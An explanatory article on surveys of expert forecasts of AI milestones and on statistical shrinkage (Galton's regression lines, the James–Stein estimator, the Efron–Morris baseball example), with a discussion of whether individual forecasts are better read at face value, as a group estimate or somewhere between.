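# Shrinking expert forecasts of AI milestones toward a group estimate

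## How experts forecast AI milestones, and three ways to read their answers

Public estimates of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a given capability come largely from surveys of experts, who disagree widely. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how many years would pass before there was an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that the median raw answer was 20 years, but about one respondent in seven said 7 years or less, and about as many said 50 or more. A ministry drafting a law may hear from only one of these people, and must then decide whether to plan for 7 years, 50, or something nearer the middle.

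Shrinkage is a standard statistical remedy for scatter among individual estimates in a group. It moves each estimate part or all of the way toward a common value, called the target. With a target of 20 years, an answer of "7 years" would move later and an answer of "50 years" would move earlier. Whether this improves the forecasts depends on why the experts differ, which depends partly on how the surveys collect their answers.

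### The three survey programmes

AI Impacts ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022 and 2023, with nearly identical questions each time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds. In 2022 the team invited researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 took part. In 2023 it added four publication venues, wrote to around 20,000 people and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to reduce self-selection by people with strong views on AI risk. The team paid participants, but not based on the accuracy of their forecasts.

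To keep the questionnaire short, the team showed each person a random subset of the questions. The HLMI question went to 1,714 people. Another 774 gave dates for full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent also dated four of 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, so each task drew about 250 estimates. The instructions told people to consider feasibility, not adoption, and for HLMI to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". HLMI forecasts are therefore conditional on that assumption, so if a war delayed the technology by a decade, the delay would not show that they were wrong.

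A fourth round took place in 2024. AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methodology lists the results of that round as "coming soon", and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still treats the 2023 round as the most recent large expert survey.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was smaller and had a different purpose. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, some of them experts in a relevant field and others "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting contests. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, with horizons from a few years to the end of the century. The organisers wanted to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether accuracy on short-term questions correlated with any particular view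 on long-term ones, as the institute explains in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Researchers can now score the participants on the short-term questions, with 38 outcomes known at the first count and another batch due in 2030. Persuasion makes the answers less useful to average, since people who have heard the same arguments may also make the same mistakes.

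The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025, asks the same people five or six new questions roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports 339 experts across the first three waves: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also answer the questions. Experts receive up to $2,000 a year, write out their reasons, and can win prizes for accuracy. Every question has written rules for deciding the outcome, which reduces disagreement caused only by people understanding the question differently.

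The panel's most useful feature for studying shrinkage is that it can ask the same people a question twice. The organisers first did this in the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both waves answered a question on AI's impact by 2040 that they had first seen about nine months earlier. The AI Impacts rounds mostly drew fresh samples, although Murphy and colleagues note that two research teams matched some later respondents to their 2016 answers. Asking the same people again shows how far each person's answer moves, which comparing two fresh samples cannot show, though nine months of AI news will have changed some minds for good reasons.

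### A year for a probability, or a probability for a year

AI Impacts asks its timing questions in two forms and randomly assigns each respondent to one form for the whole survey. In the fixed-probabilities form, respondents state the number of years until a milestone is 10%, 50% and 90% likely. In the fixed-years form, they state the probability that the milestone arrives within each of three given periods (10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI). Either way, each respondent supplies three points on a curve of probability over time, which rises from 0 toward 1. The fixed-years form produces later dates, although in principle both forms should give the same curve.

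Only the fixed-probabilities form gives a date directly. For the other half of the sample, an analyst has to fit a curve to the three points and find where it crosses 50%. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a standard two-parameter curve, to each person's answers in both forms. A two-parameter curve can't match every set of three points. In one example from Adamczewski, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve turned this into 99.98%. He found that such misfits barely change the survey's overall result. They matter more for one person's forecast, because even the "face value" of an answer may then depend partly on the analyst's choice of curve.

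Some answers don't show when, if ever, the probability of a milestone would reach one half. When asked about FAOL in the fixed-years form, the median respondent gave a 10% chance within 50 years, and at least 15% of respondents gave zero at every horizon.

LEAP handles this possibility by splitting the question in two. The organisers defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a limited cost. Panelists first gave the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, then gave a year on the assumption that this happens. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts' median answers were 80% and 2050. Because the year is conditional, a single expert who gave exactly those two answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, not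 50%, and would reach even odds only some years later.

### Why logarithms of years

Averaging, the obvious way to combine dates, fails badly with the 2023 answers because a few of them are enormous. For an even chance of HLMI, the median was 20 years and the mean was 1,310. For a 90% chance, the median was 50 years and the mean was about 457,000. Roughly 850 people answered in the fixed-probabilities form, so one reply of a little over a million years would account for nearly all of the 1,310-year mean. Adamczewski points out that nobody can answer with less than zero years but there is no upper limit, so the largest replies always dominate the mean.

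Taking logarithms before averaging removes most of the effect of extreme answers. Suppose 999 people say 20 years and one says a million. The ordinary mean is about 1,020 years. The mean of the logarithms, converted back into years, is 20.2.

Logarithms also make the spread of answers more symmetrical. The answers 7 and 50 are 13 and 30 years from the median of 20, but the ratios are similar, since 20 is 2.9 times 7 and 50 is 2.5 times 20. A log scale measures error in proportion to the wait, which is usually what planners care about. A five-year error matters much more for a milestone six years away than for one sixty years away.

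A logarithmic scale can't represent forecasts of zero years or "never". It also measures years from a starting date, so a forecast of 2043 is 20 years if made in 2023 and 17 if made in 2026. Forecasts from different rounds therefore need a common starting date before they can be compared. For his fitted curves, Adamczewski decided against averaging logarithms, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of years, because of numerical and conceptual difficulties. He used the median, which picks out the same person's answer whether or not one takes logs.

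### Measuring error

Let T be the outcome and X a forecast of it. For dates, both are base-2 logarithms of the number of years from the survey to the milestone, so an increase of one unit means the wait doubles.

The *squared error* of a forecast is (X − T)². If a milestone arrives after 10 years, an expert who said 20 years is off by one doubling and has a squared error of 1. An expert who said 40 years is off by two doublings and has a squared error of 4.

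*Bias* is the average signed error, and *variance* is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their own mean. Suppose a milestone arrives in 10 years, and two experts forecast 10 and 40 years. On the log scale, their mean is 20 years, one doubling too late, so the bias is 1. Each forecast is one doubling from the mean, so the variance is also 1. The squared errors are 0 and 4. Their average is 2, which equals the squared bias plus the variance, as it does for any set of forecasts. Pulling the two forecasts toward their own mean reduces the variance but doesn't change the bias.

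Now suppose one person gave both answers, on Monday and Friday of the same week, with no news in between. That kind of variation is *noise*, and in this case its variance is 1. Noise is different from the uncertainty an expert states, though the two are easy to confuse. Someone who gives AGI a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and who would repeat those dates on any day of the year, is very uncertain, but their forecasts contain no noise. Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the total variation in their panel's forecasts to uncertainty within forecasters and 51% to disagreement between them. Neither number measures noise, which makes up an unknown part of the disagreement. The rest of the disagreement is real difference of opinion.

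*Shared error* is the part of the error that all members of a group have in common. If three experts forecast 20, 40 and 80 years and the milestone arrives after 10, their forecasts are late by one, two and three doublings. Averaging in doublings cancels the differences among them and gives a group forecast of 40 years, which is still two doublings late. Adding more experts with the same outlook would not reduce this shared error.

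For a yes-or-no event, X is a probability and T is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The squared error is then called the *Brier score*, and lower is better. One open question in the tournament is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put this at 1% and domain experts at 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If he does not, their scores will be 0.0001 and 0.0081, a trivial difference. If he does, they will be about 0.98 and 0.83. The Brier score also rewards honest forecasts, so it suits a panel with accuracy prizes. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance expects a score of 0.21 if they report 30%, and 0.30 if they report zero.

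### Face value, the group, or something between

A single formula covers the three ways of reading an expert's answer:

shrunken forecast = target + w × (X − target)

Here w is the retained share, the fraction of the expert's distance from the target that the reader keeps. Setting w to 1 takes the expert's answer at face value, setting it to 0 replaces that answer with the group estimate, and values in between give a compromise. With a target of 20 years, calculating in logarithms gives the following results for the two experts from the 2023 survey.

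| Reading | w | Expert who said 7 years | Expert who said 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face value | 1 | 7 | 50 |
| Compromise | 0.5 | 12 | 32 |
| Compromise | 0.25 | 15 | 25 |
| Group estimate alone | 0 | 20 | 20 |

One reason to take an expert's forecast at face value is that the expert may know something the others don't. A researcher who has seen a new method early could be right to say 7 when most colleagues say 20, and shrinking that answer toward the group estimate would discard part of what the researcher knows. But a hurried guess could also produce a 7, and readers can't tell the difference from the number alone.

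A group estimate avoids relying on one person's forecast. Murphy and colleagues cite research in which a simple median performs well across many settings. Grace and colleagues are more cautious about their own data. They say that averages of many noisy predictions can be fairly accurate, but they see signs that their respondents are not accurate forecasters across the survey's range of questions. A figure in the middle of the group can also represent almost nobody's opinion. In the FAOL answers for 2080 and 2100, for example, Adamczewski found one cluster of respondents near a probability of zero and another near one.

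A compromise keeps some of what the individual may know but gives up some of the protection that the group offers. Its weakness is that someone has to choose w, and the result depends heavily on that choice. In the table, the expert's forecast of 50 years becomes either 32 or 25, depending on w. Any particular value has to be justified by evidence on whether experts who disagree with the group tend to be right to do so.

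## Galton's two regression lines and the James–Stein estimator

The retained share w is the slope of a regression line, so it can be calculated from the data. The argument goes back to the English scientist Francis Galton, who compared the heights of parents and their adult children in the 1880s. His work explains why the best guess about an unknown quantity is usually less extreme than the measurement it is based on.

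### Heights read in two directions

Galton had the heights of 205 couples and their 928 adult children. He multiplied each woman's height by 1.08 to put everyone on the male scale, then averaged each couple's heights to get a "mid-parent" height. The average height was 68¼ inches. Galton reported in *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* that children deviated from that average by only two-thirds as much as their mid-parents did. If a mid-parent was 3 inches above the average, the children were about 2 inches above it.

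Galton also found that people 3 inches above average typically had parents only 1 inch above average, not the roughly 4½ inches that reversing the parent-to-child result would suggest. He used the same table for both results, reading across the rows to predict children's heights from their parents' and down the columns to predict parents' heights from their children's. People of near-average height vastly outnumber very tall people, so an exceptionally tall man more often has parents of ordinary height than exceptionally tall ones.

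A chart of these heights therefore has two regression lines, one for predicting children from parents and one for predicting parents from children. Each slope is the covariance of the two heights (how far they vary together) divided by the variance of the height used for the prediction. A mid-parent height is the average of two people's heights, so it has about half the variance of an individual height. Dividing the covariance by this smaller variance gives a slope of two-thirds for predicting children, while dividing it by the variance of the children's heights gives one-third for predicting parents. The two lines would coincide only if each height determined the other exactly.

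Galton attributed the children's regression to ancestry. He thought children inherit partly from distant ancestors, who are average on the whole, and he compared this influence to water poured into wine. But parents inherit nothing from their children, so ancestry can't explain the line that predicts parents' heights from their children's. If each height is measured in units of its own group's spread, both slopes are about 0.47. An imperfect relationship is enough to produce regression in both directions, even if nothing pulls heights toward the average.

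### Face value follows the wrong line

The same thing happens when one of the two quantities is a noisy measurement of the other. For example, half the experts on a panel might believe a milestone is 10 years away, and the other half might believe it is 40. If each expert's mood on the day of the survey is equally likely to halve or double their answer, the first group will answer 5 or 20, and the second 20 or 80.

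Among people who share a belief, the answers are right on average. On a log scale, the answers of those who believe 40 average 40. But a reader of the survey sees only the answers and must infer the beliefs. Everyone who wrote 80 believes 40, and everyone who wrote 5 believes 10. The people who wrote 20 are evenly split between the two beliefs, so the best guess for them is 20. The reader should therefore halve each answer's distance from 20 on the log scale, which cuts the average squared error from 1 to 0.5 squared doublings.

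Stigler (1990), in *The 1988 Neyman Memorial Lecture*, used Galton's two lines to explain a result that had puzzled statisticians since the 1950s. Let X be an observation, equal to a true value θ plus noise. (In the example, θ is what the expert believes, which may be far from the date when the milestone arrives.) The regression of X on θ has a slope of 1, because the noise averages out. Taking each X at face value amounts to using this line, which Stigler called the "wrong" one, in a passage reproduced by Kasy (2025), in *Shrinkage in the Normal means model*. Someone who knows X and wants θ needs the regression of θ on X, whose slope is

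variance of θ / (variance of θ + variance of the noise)

In the example both variances are 1, so the slope is 0.5. Any noise at all brings it below 1.

### Finding the slope without seeing the true values

The obvious difficulty is that nobody can plot the true values. The slope can still be estimated from the observations alone, provided the variance of the noise is known. Take k observations, each with its own true value and its own independent noise, ε, with variance 1. If the true values were visible, the least-squares slope would be

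b = Σ(Xᵢ − X̄)(θᵢ − θ̄) / S, where S = Σ(Xᵢ − X̄)²

A bar marks a mean. S is the sum of squared deviations of the observations from their own mean, which anyone can calculate. The numerator contains the unknown true values. Yung (1999), in *Explaining the Stein Paradox*, estimates it from S, which splits into three parts when θᵢ + εᵢ replaces Xᵢ:

S = Σ(θᵢ − θ̄)² + 2Σ(θᵢ − θ̄)(εᵢ − ε̄) + Σ(εᵢ − ε̄)²

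The first part is the spread of the true values. The second averages zero because the noise is unrelated to the true values. The third averages k − 1 rather than k because the noise terms are measured from their own mean instead of from zero. The expected value of S is therefore the spread of the true values plus k − 1, so S − (k − 1) estimates that spread.

The numerator of b has the same expected value, since it equals the spread of the true values plus another product that averages zero. This gives

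b ≈ (S − (k − 1)) / S = 1 − (k − 1)/S

Suppose 11 observations have an S of 20. Noise alone would produce an S of about 10, so about half of the spread comes from real differences and the slope is 0.5.

This estimate pulls slightly too hard, because S varies by chance and appears in the denominator. When S happens to be small, 1/S is very large, so on average 1/S is bigger than one over the average S. The clearest case is when all the true values are identical and the correct slope is zero. If the noise is normal, S then follows a chi-square distribution and the average of 1/S is 1/(k − 3). The expression 1 − (k − 3)/S therefore averages exactly zero, as it should, while the version with k − 1 averages less than zero. Replacing k − 1 with k − 3 gives the James–Stein estimator in the form that shrinks toward the group's own mean:

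estimate of θᵢ = X̄ + (1 − (k − 3)/S) × (Xᵢ − X̄)

This is the shrinkage formula with X̄ as the target and 1 − (k − 3)/S as the retained share w. If the noise variance is σ² instead of 1, (k − 3)σ² replaces k − 3, so a user needs a value for σ², which is hard to estimate from a one-off survey. Willard James and Charles Stein published the original version in 1961, with a target fixed in advance and k − 2 in place of k − 3. The statistician Dennis Lindley suggested using the group mean as the target.

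### Why it works for any true values

The two regression lines make shrinkage plausible, but they don't prove that it helps when the slope is itself only an estimate. The proof depends on a lemma of Stein's for normal noise, which replaces the unknown true values in the error calculation with quantities that depend only on the data. Write c for the constant in the formula, so that w = 1 − c/S. The expected total squared error is then

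k − E[c × (2(k − 3) − c) / S]

where E means the average over repeated draws of the noise. The first k is the expected error of the raw observations, each of which contributes 1. S is always positive, so any c between 0 and 2(k − 3) reduces the error, whatever the true values are. The reduction is largest at c = k − 3. Even the cruder constant k − 1 falls inside this range once there are six or more observations.

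The formula also shows why at least four observations are needed. With three, k − 3 is zero and the range vanishes. Vassend, Sober and Fitelson point out in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox* that with two observations, one straight line runs through both points, so the two regression lines are the same and there is nothing to correct. This picture doesn't explain why three observations are too few, since three points rarely fall on one line. If the target is fixed in advance, three observations are enough, because none of the data goes into estimating the mean.

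The estimator has a defect when S is less than k − 3, because w becomes negative. With 11 observations and an S of 4, w is 1 − 8/4 = −1, so every estimate lands on the opposite side of the mean from its observation, and the highest observation gets the lowest estimate. But a small S only means that the observations are closer together than noise alone would usually leave them, so they show no sign of real differences. The *positive-part* version sets w to zero in such cases, which makes every estimate equal to the group mean. Its expected total error is lower than the plain version's for every possible set of true values.

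### Eighteen baseball players

Many statisticians doubted that this mattered in practice. John Tukey, one of the best known, said at a 1972 conference that the gains would not exceed 10%. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, responded with an example from baseball. They took 18 major-league players who had each batted exactly 45 times early in the 1970 season, and tried to predict each player's batting average (hits divided by official attempts, or at-bats) over the rest of the season. They included Roberto Clemente, an unusually good hitter, because they expected an extreme player to be hard on the method.

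The calculation needs only the 18 early averages, which *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* lists. Their grand average was 0.265. For a player of that ability, luck over 45 at-bats produces a variance of 0.265 × 0.735 / 45 = 0.00433, or a standard deviation of 0.066. The squared deviations of the 18 averages add up to 0.0824, and dividing that sum by the noise variance gives an S of about 19.03. Luck alone would give about 17 even if all the players were equally good, so the early averages contained very little evidence of real differences. The retained share is 1 − 15/19.03, or 0.212.

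Clemente had 18 hits in 45 at-bats, an average of 0.400. That was 0.135 above the group average, and keeping 0.212 of that distance gives a prediction of 0.265 + 0.029 = 0.294. Thurman Munson had 8 hits and an average of 0.178, which was 0.087 below the group average, so his prediction is 0.265 − 0.018 = 0.247. Over the rest of the season Clemente hit 0.346 and Munson 0.316. Shrinkage barely changed the size of the error for Clemente, turning a prediction 0.054 too high into one 0.052 too low. For Munson it halved the error, from 0.138 to 0.069.

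| Player | First 45 at-bats | James–Stein prediction | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | 0.400 | 0.294 | 0.346 |
| F. Robinson | 0.378 | 0.289 | 0.298 |
| Johnstone | 0.333 | 0.280 | 0.222 |
| E. Rodriguez | 0.222 | 0.256 | 0.226 |
| Munson | 0.178 | 0.247 | 0.316 |

Across all 18 players, the total squared error was 0.0755 for the raw averages and 0.0214 for the shrunken ones, a ratio of 0.28. *The Future of Indirect Evidence* (Efron, 2010) also gives a ratio of less than one-third. Not every prediction improved, however. Rodriguez's early average turned out to be almost exactly right, and shrinkage moved his prediction away from it.

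In the same table, predicting 0.265 for every player, which means setting w to zero, would have given a total error of 0.0243. Most of the improvement therefore came from no longer using the early averages as the predictions, and keeping a fifth of each player's deviation added only a little more. Once the season was over, a regression of the later averages on the early ones had a slope of about 0.19, close to the 0.212 that the formula gave without using any later results.

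The example suits the method well because equal numbers of at-bats make the noise variances nearly equal, and the rules of baseball provide a good estimate of that variance. Efron and Morris call the example contrived, although they say it was one of only three they tried and that the result was typical of their experience. The later averages also contain some luck, which adds to the error of both methods and makes the advantage of shrinkage look slightly smaller than it is.

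### The guarantee and its conditions

The version of James and Stein's theorem that uses the group mean applies to four or more observations with independent, normal errors of known and equal variance. Under those conditions, the shrunken estimates have a lower expected total squared error than the raw observations, whatever the true values are, even if they are dissimilar and unrelated. Clemente's record improves the prediction for Munson on average, even though Clemente's hits did not help Munson. Statisticians call this Stein's paradox.

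"Expected" refers to the average over many repetitions of the noise. In any single season the raw averages could win by luck.

Some of the conditions can be relaxed. Vassend and colleagues cite later proofs that cover dependent measurements and many other error distributions and measures of loss, though the estimator has to change accordingly. An independent estimate of the noise variance can replace a known one. Unequal variances cause more trouble. Morris and Lysy (2012), in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*, explain that insisting on a guarantee for every possible set of true values can then force the estimator to shrink the noisiest observations least, when they should be shrunk most. Statisticians usually give up that guarantee and assume that the true values come from a common distribution, which leads to stronger shrinkage for noisier observations. In years of work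 comparing hospitals, Morris never saw a set with equal variances. Answers in an expert survey probably come no closer to meeting the conditions.

The theorem is about total squared error, with every observation weighted equally, so a large loss on one observation is acceptable if the gains on the others outweigh it. Morris and Lysy illustrate this with success rates for heart bypass surgery at ten New York hospitals, chosen because their variances were nearly equal. Shrinkage cut the estimated total error from 10 to about 4.5, but the error for each hospital did not necessarily fall to 0.45. No estimator can beat the raw figure for every hospital in all circumstances. And if errors about some hospitals matter much more than errors about others, the standard formula may not even reduce the weighted total.

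Whether total or individual error matters more to someone who consults a single expert depends on how they chose that expert. If they picked the expert at random from the panel, their expected squared error is the panel's total squared error divided by the number of members, so a method that lowers the total also helps them. This doesn't hold if they chose the expert for a reputation for being unusual.

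### A badly chosen target

The guarantee holds for any fixed target, even one far from the truth, because the estimator sets w from the data. When the observations lie far from the target, S is large and w is close to 1, so the estimates hardly move. If w were fixed too, pulling the estimates toward a wrong number would do harm.

Efron and Morris give an upper limit on the expected error for k observations and a fixed target: k − (k − 2)²/(k − 2 + D), where D is the sum of squared distances from the true values to the target. The table applies this limit to 18 observations, whose raw expected error is 18, and compares it with the expected error of a rule that always keeps half of each observation's distance from the target. In the table, each true value lies the same distance from the target, measured in standard deviations of the noise.

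| Distance of each true value from the target | James–Stein, expected total error at most | Always keeping half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 16.6 | 45.0 |
| 10 | 17.9 | 454.5 |

With a perfect target, James–Stein removes eight-ninths of the error. With a target ten standard deviations off, it may remove less than 1%, but it does not increase the total error. The fixed rule is slightly better when half is the right share, but it produces very large errors when the target is far away.

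Rasmusen (2021), in *Understanding Shrinkage Estimators*, shows that the gain fades in the same way in a simpler case, with one observation and an "oracle" who knows the best amount of shrinkage. If the target is nine standard deviations from the true value, the oracle moves the estimate only 1/82 of the way toward the target, and the expected error falls by 1/82. The James–Stein estimator needs several observations because it must infer the right amount of shrinkage from S.

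A group mean can be a poor target even though it can't be far from all the observations. Vassend and colleagues point out that the theorem still applies if some players are recorded by their successes and others by their failures. Suppose Clemente alone is entered as a failure rate of 0.600. The average of the 18 numbers becomes 0.277, and S more than doubles, so the retained share rises from 0.212 to 0.627. Clemente's failure rate shrinks to 0.479, which implies a batting average of 0.521, far above anything he achieved. The total squared error for the 18 players is 0.068, still about 10% below the raw total, compared with a 72% reduction when all players are recorded the same way. Because the guarantee holds even for a nonsensical target, it is weak evidence that a target is good.

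### The exceptional case

The prediction of 0.294 for Clemente would have looked too low to baseball fans in April 1970. His earlier record showed he was an exceptional hitter, but the formula used only 45 at-bats and treated him as one more member of the group. Efron calls this the "Clemente problem". The person at the top of a list is usually there partly through luck, so some shrinkage is reasonable on average, but it can be much too strong for someone who really is exceptional.

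*Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* reports a simulation of shrinkage toward zero with ten true values, nine between −0.81 and 1.89 and one at 4.00, and noise of variance 1. Over 1,000 repetitions, shrinkage reduced the average total error from 10.12 to 8.13. It improved the estimates for all nine smaller values but nearly doubled the average squared error for the value at 4.00, from 1.08 to 2.04. Efron and Morris note that in a group of k observations, the expected error for one of them can reach about k/4 times its level without shrinkage, which is 4.5 times for a group of 18.

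Their remedy is the *limited-translation estimator*, which follows James–Stein but caps how far any estimate can move from the observed value. With a cap of one standard deviation of the noise, Clemente's prediction can fall by at most 0.066, from 0.400 to 0.334, which is much closer to the 0.346 he went on to hit. This cap loses only about 10% of the total advantage over the raw averages. Efron and Morris also tried a tighter cap of 0.68 standard deviations. In theory, this lowers the largest expected error for a single player from 4.60 to 1.52 while keeping 80% of the total advantage.

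The cap limits shrinkage whether a player's extreme start reflects talent or luck. Under the tighter version, Clemente's prediction was 0.351, nearly perfect. Munson's was 0.218 instead of 0.244, further from the 0.316 he actually hit, because the cap kept his prediction close to a misleadingly poor start. His error was already the largest of the 18 under ordinary James–Stein. An expert's extreme date may likewise reflect insight or error, so a cap makes most sense for a reader who worries more about missing a real insight than about believing a mistake.

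Giacomini, Lee and Sarpietro (2026), in *Individual Shrinkage for Random Effects*, argue that anyone making a decision about one particular teacher, hospital or firm should care about the error for that individual, and that standard shrinkage subjects unusual individuals to a "tyranny of the majority". Their method still pulls each estimate toward a common mean, but it calculates w from the individual's own past results instead of from the spread of the group. One version compares how well the individual's own record and the common mean each predicted that individual's outcomes, and gives more weight to whichever did better. If two hitters had the same strong first 45 at-bats, it would shrink the estimate less for one who had beaten the group average year after year than for a newcomer.

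In their simulations, these individual weights reduced the harm that James–Stein can do to outliers. In an application to US earnings data, they found that the approach could be useful even for total accuracy. They designed the approach for short records, but an expert who has answered a single survey once has no record, so the only information about how much of that answer to keep comes from other people.

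## What is being estimated when many experts forecast one milestone

The James–Stein theorem concerns several unknown true values at once, such as the 18 in the baseball example, one per player. A milestone such as HLMI has at most one arrival date, even though 1,714 researchers received the HLMI question in 2023. Whether the theorem supports shrinking their answers therefore depends on what the reader wants to estimate: each researcher's settled opinion, the dates of many different milestones, or the date of HLMI itself.

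### Each expert's settled opinion

A survey organiser may want to know what each respondent really thinks, for example to invite people from both ends of the range to a debate. Each respondent then has their own true value, and the noise is roughly independent between people, because one researcher's mood on the day has little to do with another's. The estimator suits this problem if someone has measured the noise by asking the same people twice. Survey researchers call the best retained share here the *reliability* of the answers, which is the fraction of their variance that comes from real differences of opinion.

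An accurate estimate of an expert's opinion can still be a poor forecast. In the earlier panel, half the experts believe the milestone is 10 years away, half believe it is 40 years away, and mood halves or doubles each expert's answer. The mean on the log scale is 20 years. The table gives the average error in squared doublings, measured against the experts' beliefs and against two possible dates for the milestone.

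| Retained share w | Error about the experts' opinions | Error about the date, if it is 20 years away | Error about the date, if it is 5 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |

As before, keeping half of each deviation gives the best estimates of the experts' opinions. The group mean gives the best forecast of the date, whether the milestone arrives after 5 years or 20. If the aim is a low average error, using the measured reliability as w to forecast the date keeps too much of the disagreement.

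### The dates of many milestones

James–Stein can also work across milestones. The 2023 survey covered 39 narrower tasks, each with its own true date to estimate. The observations are the panel's average forecasts, and the noise is the gap between each forecast and the date when machines can actually do the task. Suppose those gaps have a standard deviation of one doubling, the 39 forecasts have a variance of 2 squared doublings, and their average is 10 years. Then S is 38 × 2 = 76 and w is 1 − 36/76, or 0.53. A task that the panel puts 40 years away, two doublings above the average, moves to about 21 years.

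The calculation depends on how large the panel's forecasting errors are, which can be measured only for milestones that have already been reached. Asking the panel twice would not reveal these errors, since people can repeat the same wrong date. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, because if general progress were faster than the panel expected, all 39 forecasts would tend to be too late.

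Unlike a batting average, a forecast may already be shrunk toward the group. A player's average over 45 at-bats makes no allowance for how other players hit, but a forecaster can consider similar tasks before answering. Someone who feels that a task is 40 years away, but knows that similar tasks usually take about 10, may answer 20. If forecasters did this perfectly, the regression of outcomes on forecasts would have a slope of 1, and shrinking their answers again would make them worse. So the amount of shrinkage across milestones has to be estimated from past forecasts and outcomes, not from the spread of the forecasts alone.

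### One date, many forecasters

For a single milestone, extra experts add observations of the date, but no new unknowns.

If the milestone's single date is treated as k true values, one for each expert, those values are identical. They have no spread, so the correct slope would be zero and every forecast would move all the way to the mean. The James–Stein formula would not give this result, because it compares the spread of the answers with the noise, and experts' real differences of opinion add to that spread. The formula would count those differences as differences between the true values. In the panel above, it would keep about half of each deviation even though the date is the same for everyone.

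Ordinary algebra shows what shrinkage does to the average error in this case. Let X₁ to X_N be the forecasts of N experts, m their mean, V their variance and T the outcome. The derivation, worked here for any retained share w, starts from the error of one forecast after shrinkage toward m:

m + w(Xᵢ − m) − T = (m − T) + w(Xᵢ − m)

Its square is

(m − T)² + 2w(m − T)(Xᵢ − m) + w²(Xᵢ − m)²

Now average over the experts. The first term is the same for all of them. The middle term vanishes, because the deviations Xᵢ − m add up to zero. The last term averages w²V. This leaves

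average squared error = (m − T)² + w²V

The outcome T affects only the first part, and w affects only the second. Unless the experts all agree, lowering w toward zero lowers the average error, so full shrinkage minimises it whatever T turns out to be. The derivation doesn't assume that the experts are unbiased or independent, or that their errors are normally distributed.

When w = 1, this is the split into squared bias and variance described earlier. Machine-learning researchers call it the ambiguity decomposition, after a 1994 paper by Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves a version with unequal weights, and *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies the equal-weight version to probability forecasts by AI models.

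### Five forecasts and one outcome

Suppose five experts forecast that a milestone will arrive in 2, 5, 8, 15 and 30 years, and it arrives after 4. The mean forecast is 12 years, which is 8 years too late. The table uses plain years to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Expert's forecast | Squared error at face value | Forecast at w = 0.5 | Squared error at w = 0.5 | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
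| 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 64 |
| 5 | 1 | 8.5 | 20.25 | 64 |
| 8 | 16 | 10 | 36 | 64 |
| 15 | 121 | 13.5 | 90.25 | 64 |
| 30 | 676 | 21 | 289 | 64 |
| Average | 163.6 | | 88.9 | 64 |

The bottom row follows from the identity. The variance of the forecasts is 99.6, so the average error is 64 + 99.6 = 163.6 when the forecasts are taken at face value and 64 + 99.6/4 = 88.9 at w = 0.5.

Three of the five experts beat the mean, so a reader who picks one at random has a 60% chance of doing better than the mean. The reader should still expect a squared error about two and a half times the mean's, because the two late forecasts miss by 11 and 26 years. If the milestone had arrived after 20 years instead, only the expert who said 15 would have beaten the mean. The three averages would have been the same, since 20 is also 8 years from the mean of 12. Counting the experts who beat the mean is therefore a poor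 way to judge whether face value works on average.

The pattern is the same on a log scale. The mean is 8.2 years, and the average errors are 2.84 squared doublings at face value, 1.50 at w = 0.5 and 1.06 at the mean. The same three experts beat the mean, but two do so narrowly. Their forecasts of 2 and 8 years are each off by exactly one doubling, while the mean is off by 1.03.

Squared error penalizes large misses heavily, which favors the mean. The mean's advantage is much smaller with absolute error, where it misses by 8 years and the five experts miss by 8.8 on average. *Combining Forecasts (Part 1)* uses Jensen's inequality to show that the average forecast scores at least as well as the forecasters do on average under any concave scoring rule, meaning one where each further step away from the truth loses at least as many points as the last. The logarithmic score for probabilities is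 also concave, but a prize for the closest answer is not. In this example, someone who only wants to be closer than the mean more often than not, regardless of how much they lose by otherwise, would take an expert's forecast at face value.

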